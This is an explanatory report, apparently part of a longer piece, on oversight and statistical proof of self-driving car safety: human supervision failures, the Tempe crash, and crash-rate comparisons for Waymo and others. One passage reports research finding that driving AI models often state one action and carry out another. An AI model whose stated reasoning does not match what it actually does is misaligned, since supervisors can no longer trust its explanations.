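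Imitation alone doesn't seem to prepare cars for rare situations. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes imitation-trained models as still "brittle" in rare, dangerous scenarios, where training examples are few. It presents a vision-language-action model, which adds driving to a model trained on images and language. Such a model might have learned from its general training what a school bus is for, even if few appear in its driving data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes these models as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes.

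Alpamayo-R1 produces an explanation of causes along with its planned path. Further training by trial and reward raised the quality of its reasoning by 45 per cent and the consistency between reasoning and action by 37 per cent. Performance also improved as the model grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). These results support the optimists, but another AI model graded the reasoning, so the 45 per cent does not measure how many fewer failures a car would have on the road.

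A model can also drive badly even when its reasoning is sound. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a collection of rare driving scenes and compares the action each model states with the one it carries out. When the two differed, as they often did, the stated action was usually right, and making the car follow it typically improved the plan. The models therefore have useful knowledge that better engineering might bring out. The finding is less welcome for supervisors, because a car could give a sound reason for staying behind a school bus and then pull out anyway.

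Larger fleets should help because they meet more rare events. *CoReVLA* (2025) uses moments when a person takes over as training data, adjusting the model towards what the person preferred, but it also reports a shortage of suitable data on rare scenarios. *nuReasoning* (2026), published eight months later, reports much the same shortage and offers a new dataset and benchmark to address it. The shortage may be less severe for companies with large fleets, which have far more data than academic researchers. But a driverless car has nobody aboard to take over, so its developers lose that source of correction. They have to find mistakes through logs, requests for help and complaints. In Austin, some of the evidence came from cameras on another organisation's buses.

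The pessimistic view is that new places keep adding rare situations. Koopman asks what other serious hazards companies have missed that will appear as they expand to more cities. He expects end-to-end learning to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, though he doesn't claim this caused Waymo's school-bus failures. Waymo's recall report describes a conflict between prediction and a particular feature, which could happen in a system that is only partly learned.

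The floods are better evidence for his concern about expansion. Waymo had years of driverless experience in Phoenix and San Francisco before its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta. It opened in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing its cars in snow that November. But a storm also stranded cars in San Francisco, one of its oldest markets, so even a familiar city can produce conditions that a fleet cannot yet handle reliably.

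Both views can be partly right, because better models may reduce the number of difficult encounters per mile while expansion adds miles and new kinds of difficulty. If the rate halves while the example fleet's mileage doubles, the fleet still has 4,000 difficult encounters a week, and the company needs about as many people to deal with them as before.

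## Why do people fail at watching a car that nearly always drives well?

As a self-driving car gets better, its supervisor has less to do, and the remaining errors come without warning after many hours of good driving. People are poor at watching for such rare errors, and trying harder doesn't help much. Psychologists knew this from factory workers and pilots long before anyone tested a self-driving car on a public road.

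The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where an operator stood by while automatic controls ran a process. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator then has to check that the controls are working and take over when they aren't, and automation makes people worse at both.

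### Attention, trust, context and skill

Bainbridge wrote, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. More happens on a city street, so that figure is only a rough guide for cars. But the software mistakes a safety driver is watching for may come days apart. Giving the driver a small task doesn't necessarily help. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and a driver can presumably keep a hand on the steering wheel without paying attention to the road.

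Trust also grows with every uneventful mile. Someone whose car has handled the same junction 200 times has good evidence that it will do so again, but little evidence about how it would handle a situation that has never come up there. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, calls the resulting lapse in monitoring "automation complacency". It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to add errors deliberately to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

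Even a supervisor who notices the problem may not know enough to deal with it. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Drivers build up similar knowledge, such as which van has been drifting out of its lane or where a cyclist disappeared behind a bus. A person who looks up only when alerted has to act without that history.

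Skills fade too, particularly the fine timing of physical actions. Bainbridge pointed out that people take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had less practice. This is probably a minor problem for a safety driver who drives home after work. It may matter more for private owners who use driver assistance on nearly every trip, and most of all for people who learn to drive with it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

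### Google's trial with its own staff

In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they must pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

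Over the following weeks the volunteers said their commutes had become less tiring, and they stopped paying proper attention. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters that the findings were "pretty scary" and that people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness" (CleanTechnica, 2017).

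Google had planned to sell a freeway-only system that relied on the driver to take over. It dropped that plan and set out to build cars that needed no human intervention. The trial wasn't the only reason, since Waymo says it also wanted to help people who cannot drive, and CleanTechnica mentions worries about liability.

Google's account doesn't include the number of volunteers or how often they looked away, and by 2015 the company had an interest in arguing that shared control would not work. Still, the volunteers were employees who had promised to watch and knew their employer was filming them, so ordinary customers would have had less reason to keep watching.

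### How long it takes to take over

Most takeover experiments put volunteers in a driving simulator. The car drives itself while the volunteer reads or plays a game. Then an alert sounds, and researchers time how long the volunteer takes to deliberately steer or brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It cites a large collection of results in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. A car at 65 mph covers about 260 feet in the average time and more than a third of a mile in the longest.

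These figures understate the variation between people. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses the same kind of data, from a meta-analysis of 129 studies, and explains that each of its 519 values is the mean for one experimental condition. Some drivers must have been slower than the mean for their group. Liang and colleagues also report that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a car that allows only the average time would give many drivers too little time to respond.

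A driver who takes over may need another second or more to bring the situation under control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems on real roads. After setting aside turns, lane changes and stops at lights, it examines 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision (the time until the two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

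These takeovers show that a car needs some margin left after the driver responds. They don't show that the handover made those situations more dangerous, because braking takes time to work and the gap would have kept shrinking for a moment even if the person had been driving all along. The collection also includes only takeovers, so it leaves out times when a driver should have stepped in but didn't.

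Some cars give the driver very little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes when their systems reached their limits. The cars warned the driver about half a second before leaving the lane, but drivers in the large collection took 2.72 seconds on average to take over. A driver who waited for the warning would usually take over about two seconds after the car had left its lane.

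### Ten times better, twice as safe

Suppose a test car makes a serious error every 10,000 miles, or every 400 hours at an average of 25 mph, and its safety driver catches 90 per cent of these errors, so that one gets past every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the software ten times better, so that it makes an error only every 100,000 miles. The safety driver now waits 4,000 hours between errors, about two years of full-time work, and catches only 50 per cent of them. One error gets past every 200,000 miles, so the tenfold improvement in the software has made the car and driver together only twice as good.

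Both catch rates are assumptions. If the software errs every M miles and the supervisor catches a share c of the errors, one error gets past the supervisor every M/(1 − c) miles. If the software had become only three times better and the catch rate had still fallen to 50 per cent, one error would get past every 60,000 miles, and the car would be less safe than before the improvement.

The supervisor in the main example is still useful, because with nobody watching, the better car would have an uncaught error every 100,000 miles, as often as the old car did with an alert driver. But the company would struggle to measure how often its drivers caught errors. With 100 full-time safety drivers, it would see only about 50 serious errors a year, and those might be unusually hard to catch because engineers tend to fix the common and obvious ones first.

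### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit. Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The sequence below comes from the NTSB report.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
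|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
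| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

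Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software held back hard braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it didn't alert the driver. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the impact.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. This was because the two sets of radars might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a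 separate track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had looked down towards the console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her video-streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

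The crash is better evidence for trust than for tiring attention. Vasquez had been on public roads for about 39 minutes, which fits the half-hour limit, but she had set up the phone before leaving the garage. Her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB treats her distraction as typical of automation complacency, though it also calls the long look "deliberate".

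Uber had made Vasquez's job harder. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. To run more cars, it then gave both jobs to one person and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Uber also had cameras facing its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 people who had broken its ban on using phones and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

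The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a failure to deal with complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

Prosecutors placed the blame much more narrowly. They declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a sentence of three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone on her knee. She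 had told NTSB that she was using the tablet, which recorded no input from her at the time. In all three accounts, she was looking at a screen inside the car.

### What trained crews can do

Herzberg's death was the first to involve an automated test vehicle, nine years after Google began testing on public roads. Test fleets had driven far too little by then for the lack of earlier deaths to prove much, but other records also suggest that safety drivers often do their job. Automotive Fleet reports that Google's test drivers took over for safety reasons 69 times in 14 months of 2014 and 2015. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, presumably made by their own test drivers. These took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the larger collection of experiments.

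Uber's earlier record was not terrible either. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, and in one of those the safety driver had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. For most of that period, Uber still had two people in each car.

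A second person helps most if the two don't miss the same things. If two people each independently caught half the errors of the improved car in the example, together they would catch three-quarters, and one error would get past them every 400,000 miles. Two bored people who talk to each other, or who each rely on the other to watch, would do worse.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to having two people in each car. It added a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also cut the limit on time in that seat from 10 hours per shift to four, with a required break after two. At first it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB judged that the second person and the live monitoring had begun to fix Uber's poor oversight. The lower speed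 may have helped just as much, because it gives the person in the driver's seat more time to react and makes any crash less severe.

### Customers as supervisors

Tesla has asked its customers to supervise its software without a second person or a shift limit. It argues that cars using its driver assistance with a driver supervising crash less often per mile than ordinary cars. The miles its customers drive also give it examples of rare events. If the software avoids many crashes that a person would have had, the two together could be safer than the person alone, even if the person misses half of the software's errors.

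People also neglect the road in cars without driver assistance. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017) quotes an estimate that inattention contributed to half of the roughly 40,000 US road deaths in the previous year. Many drivers who use assistance step in without an alert. In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers began to act before the system switched off in 65.6 per cent of takeovers that involved braking or steering.

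Tesla's crash comparison is weak evidence, however, because its cars are newer than average and drivers choose when to use the software. They may switch it off on difficult roads, which would make its record look better. The NTSB cited inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, and civil juries have since had to divide blame between such drivers and the manufacturer. Tesla could make a much stronger case by publishing how often its customers miss the software's errors. As the earlier example suggests, that rate may rise as the software improves.

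### The Level 3 handover

A Level 3 car alerts the person when it reaches its limits, so nobody has to watch the road constantly. This solves the vigilance problem, but the person still has no mental picture of the road when they take over. And, as with requests for remote help, the system will not raise an alert when it makes a mistake with high confidence.

A United Nations regulation used in Europe and Japan generally requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after the alert before it starts to stop by itself. At 65 mph, it would travel about 950 feet in that time. Ten seconds is more than enough for the average driver in the takeover studies, but it is only about half the longest mean takeover time, so the car must still be able to stop safely when nobody responds.

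Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve when the car gives the driver more time than they need to take over, but get worse if the period is unnecessarily long, partly because people may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer, though they say this approach needs further investigation. The car would have to judge, probably from a camera, whether the driver is reading or half asleep.

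Few drivers could use a Level 3 system in 2026. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, for limited use on freeways, in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States, but left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, only for certain roads and at restricted speeds. Most people who use driving automation therefore still have to supervise the car, as Google's volunteers did in 2012.

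## How much driving proves that a car is safe without a person?

People are poor supervisors of a car that rarely makes mistakes, but that doesn't make the car safe without them. The most direct test is to let it drive alone and compare its crashes per mile with human drivers'. A few million miles can reveal a good deal about minor injuries. Deaths occur only about once per 100 million miles in the United States, so the same test for deaths takes at least hundreds of millions of miles.

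### The basic formula

Suppose a car's driving leads to r deaths per mile on average. If deaths happen independently of one another, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). When that probability is only 5 per cent, luck is a poor explanation for a clean record, and the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

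n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to show that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers in 2013. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which had 55 cars at the time, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

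One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 578 million. A fleet that passed would show only that its death rate was below the human average, perhaps by very little.

Proving a modest improvement takes far more driving. Suppose a car really is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Over a billion miles, human drivers would have about 11 deaths and the car about 9, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about 3 either way. The gap between the two grows in proportion to the miles, while the effect of chance grows only with their square root. At 11 billion miles the expected counts are about 124 and 99, and a gap of 25 stands out against chance variation of about 10. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as follows, where h is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate:

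n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. That is still true, but fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo (2026) puts its driving at more than 4 million miles a week, which would add up to 275 million miles in about 16 months. It also claims a much larger improvement than 20 per cent, and large improvements are easier to detect. But nearly all this evidence came after Waymo had removed its safety drivers, so it could not have justified removing them. A company needs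 other evidence to justify that decision, and it sets out that evidence in a safety case.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles with no human driver or specialist in the car. As of late November, it had not released a more recent figure. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

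| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Most of the counts can be calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. For example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a drop of 94.82 per cent, which means that about 58 were expected and 3 happened. The last column allows for chance in Waymo's count but not for error in the human benchmark.

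The comparison is fairly strong even with only 3 serious crashes, because the benchmark is 58. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have had about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes, with 3 against 29. The count of 3 could also be a little low, because Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms the severity of the injury, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three cases were missing, the count would be 6, and the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

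Waymo includes deaths in the serious category but does not report them separately, saying it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Human drivers in the cities Waymo served up to 2024 were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, counting each vehicle separately. At that rate, we would expect about 6 fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo had none, that would be good evidence that it is safer than an average driver, who would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of doing as well. If it had 3, an average driver would do as well or better about 15 per cent of the time.

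The conclusion therefore depends on two or three crashes and on whether 6 is the right number to expect. That number may well be too high, because the human figure includes fast suburban roads where Waymo drives less. If the expected number were 3, even no crashes at all would only just give 95 per cent confidence.

Kalra and Paddock's national rate also gives about 3 deaths over this distance, but it uses a different unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts crashes by vehicle, so comparing its record with human crashes per mile would make its cars look up to twice as bad as they are.

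Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations only test situations that humans get wrong, and a self-driving car may have kinds of fatal crashes that humans don't.

### What the insurers found

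Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, and others described events on private land, cars under manual control or incidents that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Removing these left 736 crashes.

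The researchers then read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They counted 159 that met this standard, including doubtful cases. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Its cars ran into the back of someone only twice in the whole period. They had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above that of human drivers, but with so few crashes the difference could easily be due to chance.

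Austin was the exception, with a Waymo rate 3 per cent above the human one, based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate 48 per cent below the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million rider-only miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there.

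The study is a useful check, but only partly independent. Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier joined Waymo's researchers in writing guidelines for such comparisons. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, which is subjective. The results look consistent, though, since the files mentioned police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes they considered reportable and 16 per cent of those they did not. The study is still a preprint. A bigger limitation is that Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its miles since the data ended.

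Insurance claims don't depend on what drivers tell the police. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study covering 25.3 million miles. Future Transport-News' *Waymo and Swiss Re analyse safety benefits of autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Its claim rates were 88 and 92 per cent lower, respectively, than a baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion human-driven miles. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the rates were still 86 and 90 per cent lower, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from using newer vehicles.

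Two injury claims are too few to support a precise estimate, even though about 25 would have been expected. Liability claims are also a narrower measure than crashes, because a collision that was entirely someone else's fault may not appear in them. The study's agreement with IIHS matters more than its exact percentages, because the two used different data on human drivers and would probably not share the same errors.

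### Is the human benchmark fair?

The percentage reductions Waymo reports depend heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This variation in the benchmark is the main reason Waymo can claim a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco but only 65 per cent in Los Angeles.

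The human benchmark for San Francisco deserves suspicion because it depends so much on the method used. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimated that human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate for human drivers. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. Waymo adjusts upwards for crashes that drivers don't report, and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's method makes more sense for a fleet that drives downtown.

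Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is still 47 per cent below the less generous figure of 1.27. The comparison is harsh on Waymo because it counts every injury anyone alleged after a Waymo crash, but only those human drivers' crashes that were reported to the police.

The adjustment for unreported crashes makes less difference. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without Waymo's correction for this, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct for it in its comparisons of serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any underreporting there would make human drivers look safer than they are.

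Another complaint is that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of the 58 serious crashes but drove none of the miles, Waymo would still have had 3 serious crashes, compared with 29 for the other drivers. That would be strong evidence that its cars are better than ordinary careful drivers, though perhaps not the best ones.

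### Easier roads and emptier cars

Quartz reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by leaving out freeways and matching the districts where its cars drive. It can't match the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the IIHS data, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars do a lot of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

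Weather probably skews the comparison in Waymo's favour, because the company takes its cars off the road before some storms, while many human drivers keep driving and their crashes count towards the benchmark. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it provides almost no evidence about freeways, from which California barred Waymo in November 2026.

Waymo's cars also drive many miles with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars in reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. This explains some of the difference in injuries but probably not most of it. Airbags in Waymo's cars go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes.

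### Problems that a crash average can hide

Waymo keeps changing its software, so its total mileage includes miles driven by older versions. The company responds that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Comparing its successive data releases gives a little evidence about the newer software. Waymo (2026) reported 92 per cent fewer serious crashes after about 170 million miles, and 94 per cent fewer in the next release, after 220 million.

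Subtracting that release from the latest one gives the figures for April to June 2026. Waymo had roughly 30 injury crashes in those months, compared with about 160 expected from its benchmark, and apparently no serious ones, compared with about 8 expected. These figures are rough because Waymo rounds its percentages and some police reports may have been outstanding. Still, they suggest that Waymo's good average doesn't just reflect earlier, better software, though they can't rule out a new fault that rarely causes an injury.

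Waymo's school-bus violations came from such a fault. Waymo knew of no collisions when it filed its recall, so the violations had no visible effect on the crash rate. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, makes the general objection in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), citing gridlock that robotaxis had recently caused in San Francisco.

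Even a large crash count can miss dangerous habits that rarely lead to a crash. It will reflect running red lights, which happens often and frequently ends in a collision. But a driver can pass a stopped school bus many times before a child steps out, and a fleet could do so far more often than people do without noticeably changing its injury rate. Regulators therefore need separate counts of serious violations.

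The crash rates also reflect human help. Remote assistants answered questions throughout the 271 million miles, and other staff decided when to stop the service. Waymo says that remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning, and the whole system's record is what matters to someone deciding whether to take a ride. But that record supports taking the person out of the car only if the remote assistants and other staff remain. Nobody has published a crash rate for Waymo's cars without assistants, and there may never be one.

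### One child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica, just after dropping off a passenger outside an elementary school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo hit her near its right headlight, and she then walked to the kerb. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

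The details of this crash reveal questions that a crash rate would not. The speed limit where it happened was 25 mph, but about 40 feet earlier the car had been in a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph it covered about 25 feet per second, so a slightly lower speed might have let it stop in time or at least softened the impact. Investigators can ask whether the software should treat a queue outside a school as a place where children may appear, and engineers can test a change. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

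One collision is too little evidence to show whether Waymo's cars hit children more or less often than human drivers do. It is presumably one of the 7 pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's count, against 93 expected, and one more like it would have changed the reduction from 93 per cent to 91. The car may still have driven badly that morning, despite Waymo's good average.

A single case is most valuable when it exposes a fault that could recur. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. Moving with a person underneath the car was clearly a fault, whatever Cruise's crash rate.

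### Why supervised miles count for less

Until a company has driven without safety drivers, it has to rely on miles driven with them. It can measure how often the drivers took over, but this rate depends on the drivers as well as the software. Nervous drivers take over when the car didn't need help, and inattentive drivers miss errors, which then aren't counted. The company can also lower the rate by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

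Developers can simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, and Kalra and Paddock cite Google as an example. These simulations make disengagement counts much more useful, but the results depend on how well the simulation predicts what other road users would do. Disengagements are most informative when one company compares its own results on the same routes under the same rules. They are poor evidence for ranking companies and can't be converted into a crash rate.

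A good crash record with safety drivers is also hard to interpret, because it reflects the car and driver together. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million supervised miles without a death. By the basic formula, their combined death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the drivers caught 90 per cent of the errors that would have killed someone, the software alone could still have a rate of up to 10.9, ten times the human average. To show that the software alone was below 1.09, the fleet would need to drive 2.75 billion supervised miles without a death, and the company would also have to know what share of fatal errors the drivers caught.

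In the IIHS data, the automated car struck the other party in 17 of 105 reportable crashes across all companies when nobody was at the wheel, but in only 4 of 53 when a person was in the car to take over. Safety drivers may have prevented some collisions of this kind, but the numbers are small and the two groups of cars drove in different places.

### What other companies publish

American companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate for either company, because only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage by location and match its crashes to the federal reports, so outsiders can recalculate its crash rate if they trust the mileage.

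Tesla has since started to publish its own count, which had reached 3.1 million miles with no injuries by 18 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag. If that record is complete, the basic formula puts Tesla's rate of injury crashes below about 0.97 per million miles. That is lower than the human rate of 1.42 that IIHS found in Austin, where Tesla had driven most of those miles, but it doesn't show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo, whose rate is 0.67. Tesla has still driven far too few miles to show how often its cars have crashes with serious injuries. By Waymo's benchmark, an average human driver would have about an even chance of driving 3.1 million miles without one.

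Even the result for injuries is less convincing because Tesla's cars kept to low speeds in Austin, and chase cars followed some of them for part of the period. Tesla's customers have driven many more miles using driver assistance, but those miles can't show that the cars are safe without a person, because the customers were supervising.

Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by July 2026. Even with no crashes, that distance could only show that its crash rate was below about 6.8 per million miles, a limit well above the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the IIHS study. Trucks on freeways also need their own benchmark.

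Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating supervised miles from driverless ones. Companies must already know these figures to run their fleets, so reporting them should take little extra work.

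## How do companies decide to take the safety driver out?

A company has to decide that its cars can drive without a safety driver before they have driven enough miles without one to prove it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo's cars drove only 65,000 miles around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and the end of September 2020. Waymo opened the service to the public in October 2020. Even if nobody had been hurt, 65,000 miles could show only that the cars had fewer than about 46 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.95 per million.

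Waymo therefore had to use evidence from supervised driving, test tracks and simulation to predict how its cars would drive without a safety driver. Developers usually set out this kind of prediction in a safety case.

### A safety case, step by step

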